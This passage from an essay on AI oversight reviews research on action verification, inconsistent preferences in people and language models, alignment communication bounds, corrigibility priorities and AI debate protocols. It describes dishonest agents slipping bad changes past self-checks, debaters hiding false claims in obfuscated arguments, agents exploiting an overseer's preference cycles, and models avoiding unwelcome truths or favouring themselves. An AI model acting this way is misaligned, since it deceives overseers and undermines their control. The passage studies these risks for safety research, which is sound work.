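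Some researchers have therefore turned from testing the system to checking each output. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that prove their answers correct, so that a user can trust the answer to a particular input. But most software changes come with no precise statement of what a proof would have to establish. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less formal procedure called BlackSwan. Before an agent does anything that would change its surroundings, it predicts the effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and looks for evidence of each in what it has already seen or can look up without changing anything. It goes ahead only if none of these objections holds up. For the retry rule, an agent might suspect that some bank treats a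 second attempt as a second charge, and then find the incident log. But the agent decides which objections to raise and what counts as refuting them, so the procedure helps with honest mistakes but offers little protection against an agent trying to get a bad change through.

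## When people and learned systems lack consistent preferences

Short methods of verification save work by letting a few answers settle many comparisons, which requires some regularity in the overseer's preferences. An overseer who compares a proposal with every rival in turn only has to give the same answer when a question is repeated or its options are reordered. She can skip some comparisons if her preferences are also transitive. For example, if she prefers the mild fraud filter to the strict one and the strict one to the extreme one, nobody has to ask her to compare the mild and extreme filters. The shortest messages in economic theory also require preferences that are convex or follow a known formula. Otherwise, a description of the prices can be as long as a description of the preferences themselves.

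The short "driver's test" for an AI agent works only if the agent values outcomes by a weighted sum of known features and always chooses the option those weights rank highest. Checking a model against labelled examples requires weaker assumptions about preferences, but the people who supply the labels must still have one settled judgment about each case.

### Three filters, none of them best

Suppose a manager has to choose one of three fraud filters. When she compares any two, she prefers the one that does better on at least two of three measures.

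| Filter | Fraud stopped per year | Honest purchases declined | Delay at checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $3 million | 15,000 | 2 seconds |
| Green | $2.5 million | 5,000 | 3 seconds |
| Blue | $2 million | 10,000 | 1 second |

She prefers Red to Green, because Red stops more fraud and is faster. She prefers Green to Blue, because Green stops more fraud and declines fewer honest purchases. But she prefers Blue to Red, because Blue declines fewer honest purchases and is faster. Her preferences form a cycle, so her approval of Red depends on the comparison. An agent can get Red approved by offering Green as the alternative, and a rival agent can get Red rejected by mentioning Blue.

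If she has to confirm that nothing on the list is better, she will reject all three filters. None of them is the best, so no number of questions could verify that one is. She could also lose money. If she starts with Blue and pays $10,000 for each change she considers an improvement, an agent can move her to Green, then Red, then back to Blue, at a cost of $30,000. A weaker standard avoids both problems. If she prefers each of the three to having no filter, she can confirm that Red is better than nothing, whatever else is on the list.

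The same cycle can arise in a group whose members are all consistent. If three managers each care about a different column of the table and decide by majority vote, they will prefer Red to Green, Green to Blue and Blue to Red.

An overseer may also have no preference between two options. Suppose another manager can't decide whether Red's extra $500,000 of fraud prevention is worth 10,000 more declined purchases. If she were exactly indifferent between Red and Green, any small improvement to Green would make her prefer it. But she may still be undecided between Red and a version of Green that declines 4,900 purchases, or one that declines 5,100. Her preferences are then incomplete. If she blocks only changes for the worse, an agent can replace Green with Red, and then Red with the version of Green that declines 5,100 purchases. She approves both steps and ends up with a filter that is plainly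 worse than her first one. She can prevent this with little effort by comparing each proposal with the current filter and every earlier one.

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky found students whose choices between gambles formed cycles. They chose the larger prize when the odds looked almost the same, and the better odds when the difference in odds was obvious. Michel Regenwetter and others later argued that most data of this kind also fit people who are consistent at any one moment but change their minds between questions, so researchers still dispute how common true cycles are.

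The effect of wording is better established. In 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the programme with a certain outcome as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 per cent chose it. An AI agent that writes its own proposals also chooses their wording.

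### Values or mistakes

An AI system might try to get around these inconsistencies by working out what the overseer really values from everything she does, and treating the rest as mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for the way she turns her values into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour:

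π = p(R)

Suppose a manager always picks the mild filter. She may care about honest customers and choose well, she may have the opposite values and reliably choose the worst option by them, or she may have no values and choose out of habit. These explanations can predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would not show which is true. The difference still matters, because if the first explanation is true, an AI that acted on the second would give her the filter she hates most.

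Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, which here means the pair (p, R) with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help either. Any pair that reproduces the manager's behaviour is enough to compute that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanation from habit is already about that short, because it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero. The true explanation may well be longer, because it has to describe her values and her biases separately. Reversing two signs turns the true explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length.

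They concluded that an observer needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation can't supply, though these assumptions might be simple. People constantly make them about each other, as when they treat regret as a sign of error. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested such assumptions in 2019. Their program learned the biases of simulated agents along with their rewards, either by assuming that the agents were nearly rational or by using tasks where it already knew the rewards. The results were mixed.

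Treating the overseer's verdict as the standard is a reasonable policy, and it avoids having to separate her values from her mistakes. But the policy is itself an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. It also doesn't determine what is acceptable when her verdict changes with the wording, as in the disease problem, where the choices alone don't show which group made the mistake.

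The same ambiguity affects tests of AI systems. An agent that picks the mild filter in a driver's test may share the overseer's values, or it may favour whichever option comes first.

### Rankings fitted to language models

Language models are convenient subjects for this research, because researchers can put the same question to them thousands of times. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and fitted a ranking to the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

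P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap between the averages equals the square root below it, for instance, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more its preferences resemble a single consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models became larger. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all trios of outcomes, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of trios formed cycles. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

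This is good evidence of order, but an overseer may need more. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million trios, so even a cycle rate of 0.1 per cent would leave about 20,000 cycles that an opponent could exploit. Models that can only answer "A" or "B" also can't indicate that they have no preference. A consistent ranking may also be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

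*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that fitting a ranking to a fixed list is too easy a test. If a manager prefers the mild filter to the strict one, she should still prefer the mild one after it is improved to decline fewer purchases. Ajayi and colleagues therefore took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks by people and another AI model, they kept 100 of these seven-step "value ladders". They had models compare each step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose each step at least as often as the one below it.

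Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this condition on 41.3 per cent of its 3,000 curves, the smaller Mini on 54.1 per cent and the still smaller Nano on 25.3 per cent. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.6, 74.3 and 58.2 per cent, so reasoning helped more than size did. The test is strict, since one small dip in a curve counts as a failure. Seven different win rates in random order would rise steadily only once in 5,040 times, so the models' preferences are far from random, but they are too irregular for an overseer to infer safely from one answer how a model would treat a slightly better option.

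Wording affects models' answers too. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that sampling several phrasings of a moral question reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing would miss. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ask a language model how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should need $10 to accept the second in place of the first. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers to such questions. An overseer who lets a language model answer on her behalf may therefore add its inconsistencies to her own.

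Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, objected that most of this research records what models say they prefer when nothing depends on the answer. They had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then carry out the chosen one. Cycles again became rarer as models became more capable. In several models, however, an option's position strongly affected the choice. Wang and colleagues removed this effect statistically, which an overseer who asks a question only once cannot do.

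They also found that all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. On their scale, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one from the reference category only about 14 per cent of the time. This matters for oversight because an agent with this preference might be reluctant to tell an engineer that her plan is bad.

### Whether a stated preference predicts action

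The driver's test assumes that an agent acts on the preferences its answers reveal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this assumption with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted a ranking to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had not been fitted to.

An agent with the right ranking whose answers matched it 94.4 per cent of the time would still fail a ten-question test about 44 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent and the test allowed none. The overseer could ask each question several times, but this would not remove a consistent bias.

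Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model ranked high in one version and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which. Over 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when prompted to, since entries written under an instruction stressing the importance of performing well won 76.8 per cent of the time. Although the fitted rankings were real, the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't motivate the models to write better.

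Other experiments did find a connection between preferences and behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers told models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. All the models made more attempts for some recipients than for others, and the number of attempts correlated with how much they said they would like a donation to that recipient. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may affect what a model chooses and how long it persists more than they affect the quality of its work.

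A model's answers to questions can be misleading even about its choices. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu and colleagues compared the principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found that they differed substantially. Wang and colleagues objected that these scenarios, such as a trolley heading towards five people, were still hypothetical. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test using games with payoffs for the model and its partner and consequences for the environment. The researchers fitted each model's preferences to its answers and used them to predict its choices in the final round, when it had no later rounds to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. An overseer who relied on the answers would have underestimated how far the models favoured themselves.

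### Agreement on many objectives

Even people and AI systems with perfectly consistent preferences may need a lot of communication to agree on what matters. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi studied how much in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). His model has N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Objective j gives each possible state of a task a score fⱼ between 0 and 1. Each agent has private information and its own initial beliefs about the state. The agents exchange messages until every two agents i and k expect nearly the same score on every objective:

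Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the disagreement they tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Nayebi's general lower bound is that, for some objectives and some initial information, any procedure must exchange a number of bits on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the work, contains the proof. Suppose two managers each hold a private number, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two. To agree on the objective to within 0.01, each manager must know the other's number to within 0.02. An estimate that precise covers an interval 0.04 wide, so each manager must tell the other which of about 25 intervals their number falls in, which takes five bits. Halving the tolerance ε adds one bit, which is why the bound contains log(1/ε). If every objective depends on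 new private numbers, M objectives take M times as many bits.

The factor N² comes from counting every pair of agents separately, which overstates the communication needed in this example. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, but 99 of them could each send their number to the remaining person, who would send the total back. This takes 198 messages, although each has to be somewhat longer. Other objectives can require far more communication than the bound. Two parties needed a million bits to settle the single question of whether a plan touches a forbidden resource.

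Most of Nayebi's assumptions make it easier for the agents to agree. The agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, know what kinds of information the others have, and exchange honest messages that always arrive intact. In the proof, they also start with the same beliefs. Real people and AI systems have none of these advantages, so they should find agreement harder.

The bound is still modest unless M is enormous. At five bits each, a thousand objectives take about as much information as a hundred words of text. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable follows only if human values contain exponentially many objectives that must be settled separately. The theorem doesn't measure how many there are, and agents can settle many objectives together if those objectives all depend on the same few weights.

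His stronger bounds include D, the number of possible states. For a natural class of procedures, the resources needed grow with M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)], where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If they start with the same beliefs, ν is zero and the number of states no longer affects this bound. For agents with limited computing power, he calculates that his own procedure could take more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even with two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances. That makes his procedure impractical, but another might be much faster. He also proves that agents who learn only by sampling may need about a billion samples to discover a disagreement about a one-in-a-billion event, so he recommends concentrating oversight on the states where errors would be most dangerous.

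These results don't show whether approving a single action is hard or easy for an overseer. Nayebi points out that his model can cover agreement about actions if the objective scores the best action 1 and the others 0. But with two parties, one objective and a loose tolerance, the general bound is only a few bits. If Stripe's engineers needed a separate objective for each of some 67,600 changes a year, at five bits each, the total would be about 42 kilobytes, and the engineers would spend far more effort deciding on their answers than sending them.

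### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi proposes avoiding this problem by agreeing on a few objectives that nearly everyone can accept. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), he gives an agent five objectives, in order of priority: defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid large effects on what can be achieved later, and do the assigned task. These are meant to make the agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

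The agent may not trade a higher objective for a lower one. Weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 would ensure this if the agent could only pass or fail each of the first four objectives and scored between 0 and 1 on the fifth, the task. An agent that failed the first objective, deferring, would lose 16 points, and the other four are worth only 15 together. If it could fall short on the first objective by as little as 0.01, that objective's weight would have to exceed 1,500 for the smallest shortfall to outweigh those 15 points.

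Nayebi proved that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in a game where a person can switch it off, even if neither side knows everything about the situation. He extended the result to many steps and bounded the chance of failure when the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly. If attackers may have modified the agent, no program can decide in every case whether the agent will ever break the rules, for the same reason that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. But a program can efficiently check whether the agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps.

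This gives the overseer less to verify because the standard covers less. The agent that proposed the retry rule could wait for approval, leave the off switch alone and honestly report everything it knew, and a bank might still charge customers twice. The fourth objective would catch this only if someone had included customers' money among the things it protects. For the fifth, someone would still have to specify what counts as a good retry rule, which was the original difficulty. Strict priorities also mean that, when the agent is uncertain, tiny differences in its estimates of a higher objective can override every objective below it. Simple tests of the next step, such as whether the agent waited for approval, reduce this problem because many actions pass them equally well.

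### Whether "acceptable" is simpler than "best"

An overseer who only wants to know whether an action is acceptable can perhaps do without most of her preferences. Ranking all 1,048,576 versions of the retry rule takes about 19 million bits, while marking each version as acceptable or not takes about one million. Describing an arbitrary set of acceptable versions still takes far more information than naming the single best version, which takes only 20 bits.

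Acceptability is simple when a short rule defines it. For example, a rule might require a filter to stop at least $2 million of fraud and decline at most 15,000 honest purchases. All three filters in the cycle meet this rule, and a filter that meets it remains acceptable even when a better one comes onto the market.

If an overseer's preferences form a cycle, she may be unable to confirm that an action is the best option, because there may be no best option. If her preferences are consistent but irregular, she can confirm it, but she may need a million comparisons. She avoids both problems if she instead checks each action on its own against a threshold, as long as she applies the threshold the same way each time.

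Großmann (2026) partly accepts this case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that human values don't define a unique, fixed target, because they differ between people, conflict and change. But people can still specify a narrow target, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. Proving that a system will always meet even a clear target may be intractable, though he adds that such results describe the worst case and don't rule out easy checks for particular systems.

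There is little evidence that real standards of acceptability are short, though Zhou and Ackerman's experiment offers a hint about AI systems. Models wrote no better when the prompt promised an outcome they ranked highly, but they wrote worse when winning would fund something generally harmful. Those entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for which the prompt promised nothing. A rough distinction between harmful and harmless may therefore affect models' behaviour more than a detailed ranking does. But the researchers chose harms that the models' developers had probably trained them to avoid, so the result is weak evidence about less obvious harms.

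Other findings suggest that even rough categories are hard to define. Wang and colleagues had 20 models label questions on 15 features, including the risk of harm. The models' agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Großmann describes researchers who tried to remove bias from language software by deleting the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeping the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which associations are harmful. A direct test would compare how many answers it takes to predict a person's approvals with how many it takes to predict her rankings, but none of these experiments did this.

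A short rule may also change over time. Großmann warns that AI systems can change the preferences by which people later judge them. An engineer who has approved a thousand of an agent's changes may come to accept code she would have rejected at the start, and no one could tell from the approvals alone whether the agent's work had improved or her standard had fallen.

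## Debate between AI systems before a judge who reads little

A single prover may need a million bits to prove that a plan touches none of an overseer's forbidden resources. A debate can settle the question with 22 bits if a second AI system looks for violations. The second system uses 20 bits to name one of the company's 1,048,576 resources, and the judge reads two more bits to check whether the plan touches it and whether the overseer has forbidden it. If either answer is no, she concludes that the plan breaks no rule, because the second system would have named any real violation.

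The judge's conclusion depends on the second system, which must see both the plan and the forbidden list, even though the list may be confidential. The system must also be able to find a violation and have a reason to report it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, wanted to supply that reason through training, by rewarding whichever system convinces the judge.

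Many claims depend on a long calculation rather than a single fact. Beth Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination for such claims in 2020. One system, the writer, writes out every step of the calculation. The other, the critic, points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose an agent claims that the new retry rule would have recovered $400,000 from last year's failed payments, and writes down a running total after each payment. If the final total is wrong, the critic can point to the first wrong entry. The judge can then expose the error with one addition, because the entry before it is correct.

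### How many bits the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little such a judge can read and still always decide correctly. They consider a function f that assigns the answer 0 or 1 to every input x of n bits. One system argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns writing single bits for a fixed number of rounds, k. The judge M may read any bit of the input or the transcript, and can choose each one in light of those she has already read. If α₁, α₂ and so on are the bits from the system arguing for 0, and β₁, β₂ and so on are the bits from its opponent, the debate has to satisfy two conditions:

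if f(x) = 1, then ∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ such that M(x, α, β) = 1

if f(x) = 0, then ∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ such that M(x, α, β) = 0

Whatever the dishonest system writes, the honest one has a reply that leads the judge to the right answer. The *debate query complexity* of f, written DQC(f), is the number of bits the judge must read in the worst case, minimized over all debates that meet these conditions.

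The main upper bound comes from cross-examination. Any function of this kind has a circuit, which is a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

The writer, who argues for 0, records the output of every gate. The critic names one gate, and the judge reads its number, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits. She then reads three more bits, which are the recorded values of that gate's output and its two inputs. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, the critic wins. The critic also wins by naming the final gate if the writer has recorded a 1 there. A writer who is wrong about f must therefore either record the true final answer and lose, or record an output somewhere that doesn't follow from its inputs, which the critic can name.

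Parity is a simple example. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Someone working alone must read every bit, because changing any one of them reverses the answer. With 1,048,576 bits, a circuit can combine the first two bits, then combine the result with the third bit, and so on, using 1,048,575 gates. The critic needs 20 bits to name a gate and the judge reads three more, so she reads 23 bits in all. (The paper formally builds its circuits from AND and OR gates only, which would take about three gates for each of these steps and raise the total to 25.)

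The judge must read at least 21 bits to decide this parity by debate. If she read only 20, choosing each after seeing the ones before it, she might look at different places in different debates, but at no more than 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 places altogether. The input has one more bit than that, so there would be an input bit she never reads in any debate. Changing that bit would change the correct answer but not which system can win. By the same argument, DQC(f) is at least log₂ n for any function that depends on all n of its input bits. A judge who chooses at random which bits to read, and who may be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 for this parity.

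The paper's central theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the functions in a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer can also consult a reference table of polynomial size, which can depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

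A computation in PSPACE may take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, too many to write down. In the 2018 version of debate, the writer instead states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through. The critic says which half contains an error, the writer gives the midpoint of that half, and after 1,000 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to one step. But the judge still has to process a long transcript to reach her verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have the writer also do the judge's calculation, gate by gate. The critic points to a mistake in that calculation, the judge checks one gate, and the number of bits she reads is again logarithmic.

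The converse uses the same counting as the parity argument. A judge who reads c log₂ n bits can look at fewer than nᶜ places across all possible debates, so a table of polynomial size can list everything she might read and how she would react. The systems can leave out any round she would never look at. The remaining debate has polynomial length and can be judged by anyone with the table, and such debates decide only questions in PSPACE/poly.

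According to the paper's conclusion, a judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is too optimistic, because the bound depends on the size of the computation as well as the size of the input. For a computation with 2⁴⁰ gates (about a trillion), the bound is 43 queries. Still, nobody is likely to prove soon that any familiar problem needs many more queries than parity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a problem in NP needed log₂ n + 6 queries, any circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

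### What the count leaves out

The judge's reading is a tiny part of the work. The writer produces a transcript of about a million bits for the parity of a million bits, and about a trillion bits for the larger circuit. Somebody also has to store the transcript so that the writer can't change an entry after the critic points to it. In this model, the writer and the critic both have unlimited computing power.

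The provers also need the input. The paper's definition describes them at one point as not knowing it, and later as both seeing it. The proofs work only if both see it, since the writer has to run the computation on the input and the critic has to find where the computation went wrong.

The judge also needs prior knowledge that the count doesn't include. She has to know exactly which function she is deciding and which circuit computes it, or she can't tell what gate 700,000 should have done. This is easy for parity, where every gate does the same thing, but nobody has a circuit that computes whether a retry rule is acceptable. An engineer could have two systems debate how much money the rule would have recovered, but she would first have to decide which figures make it acceptable. If the computation needs a reference table, someone also has to supply a correct one, and the theorem doesn't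 provide a method for doing so.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open problems. They ask whether debates between real language models would need only logarithmically many queries, and whether the results would hold if the debaters had limited computing power. They also ask how many questions about human values a debate would have to include, whether a third debater would help, and what happens when the judge is an opaque system, such as a language model, whose workings the debaters can't use.

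### Asking people about a single step

Three of the same researchers, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, had already made progress on limited debaters and human judgement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). They treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers a question in one step without revealing how. A computation can then include steps like "Does this clause of the contract mean what the client intended?" The judge can ask people such questions, but the debaters have to predict the answers.

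The theorem IP = PSPACE, on which safe distillation relies, does not hold in general when a computation can consult an oracle, meaning a black box that answers questions. Using two competing provers avoids this problem because cross-examination does not require looking inside a step. One prover writes out the full record of a computation with T steps, the other picks one step, and the judge checks it. If that step is a question for the oracle, the judge asks a person. The number of human judgements is constant, however large T is. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. An honest debater needs only on the order of T log T steps, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

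People often disagree, however, so the oracle's answer may be a probability, such as the share of people who would say yes. Small errors in these shares could then add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the share of people answering yes changed by at most one percentage point for every question, the chance that the computation ends in yes would change by less than K points. A computation that averages many people's answers meets this condition with a small K, but one that checks whether an odd or even number of them said yes does not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

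Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The writer leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the critic objects to the estimate, the judge puts the question to a sample of people and checks whether the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. If the critic doesn't object, the debaters settle the answer with a random number, which they generate together so that neither can choose it. They then go on to the next step.

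The number of human answers needed for this check is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on T, but the constant is so large that nobody would run the protocol as printed in the paper. The judge draws 192(150K)² ln 100 samples, about 20 million when K is 1, because she has to detect an error in the claimed share as small as one part in 600. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least three times in five, although repeating the debate would improve the odds. The researchers also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof, with different constants, and advise readers to trust that one.

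The human answers are for training. Once the systems are in use, they still debate, but the overseer trusts the writer's output unless the critic objects. An engineer who approved a retry rule this way would be relying on the training having worked. The oracle's answers also count as correct by definition, so if most people make the same mistake about a question, the debate reproduces it.

### Errors that neither side can find

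Doubly-efficient debate requires the writer to set out its argument in full. For a large software change, this would mean documenting every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. In a recursive debate, the systems expand only the part they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work in a code review. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function, the critic disputes one call to a software library, and in the end they disagree only about which version of the library is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

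But a dishonest system can break a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments. Suppose a debater claims that the 600-digit number on the engraved padlock, a product of two large primes, is itself prime. A standard test quickly shows that it is not, so both sides know the claim is false. The debater then divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the critic challenges one range, the debater divides that into ten as well. Eventually, the critic can find a false claim only by factoring the number, which is impractical. If the critic guesses, it will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim, and the judge will rule for the wrong side.

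The query-complexity theorems assume systems with unlimited computing power, which could factor the number. Real systems can't, and losing such debates during training would discourage a critic from criticizing honestly.

Prover-estimator debate gives the critic an easier job. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains an amount proportional to the estimator's error, and if it is wrong, it loses a corresponding amount. In rounds before the last, the error is measured by checking whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier ones.

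Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that the overall claim fails because one of the ten is false, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average it gains nothing. Hiding the error no longer helps the prover, because it would have to find the error itself to gain anything.

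The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that some estimator can achieve this with a limited amount of computation relative to the prover's. But the limit contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and this factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which would take exponential time to compute, so it shows only that a suitable estimator exists. A real system would have to become one through training.

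### The stability assumption

An estimator that may express doubt can also attack sound arguments. If a claim depends on 100 subclaims that are all true, a dishonest estimator can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so an honest prover gains little from exposing the errors, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

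Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the honest prover can find a *ρ-stable* way to break up its claim. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, however the errors are correlated, then

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

Suppose that eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the 12 do. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, the average number of wrong ones is 8ε, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 8ε/2 = 4ε, and ρ is 4. When a conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, the worst possible value for 100 subclaims.

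A low ρ makes training practical. With d rounds, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and trainers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. For five rounds with 12 subclaims each, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4. In an ordinary recursive debate, a critic picking subclaims at random would find a single hidden error only once in about 250,000 debates. But the saving requires many subclaims per round, and the factor 2³ᑫ grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, q, reaching about 69 billion for 12.

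If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Stability protects against these false rejections, while the guarantee against false approvals holds without it. A false rejection is safer for an overseer than a false approval, but the protocol may exclude many of the claims she cares about. For example, "No bank will charge a customer twice" is false if a single bank does, so it is as unstable as a claim can be unless the prover can find overlapping evidence for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a software developer could supply many tests that together make a fault unlikely, even if some of them prove little. They also suggest using software to check mathematical proofs, which can fail at any step.

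The theorem concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Three of the researchers found an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability, and they corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

### Experiments with human and model judges

In the theorems, the judge never makes a mistake about the step she checks. Experiments can show how well real judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending a different statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged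 for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

People who judged a debate alone were right 41.3 per cent of the time beforehand and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. The debate judges happened to start well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so some of their improvement may be a drift back towards it. Even 57.6 per cent is a weak basis for approving anything. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, and further discussion among the judges added no measurable improvement. In the pooled debate data, judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time,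 but they made up only 28 per cent of the total.

Reading the debates had mixed effects on model judges. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

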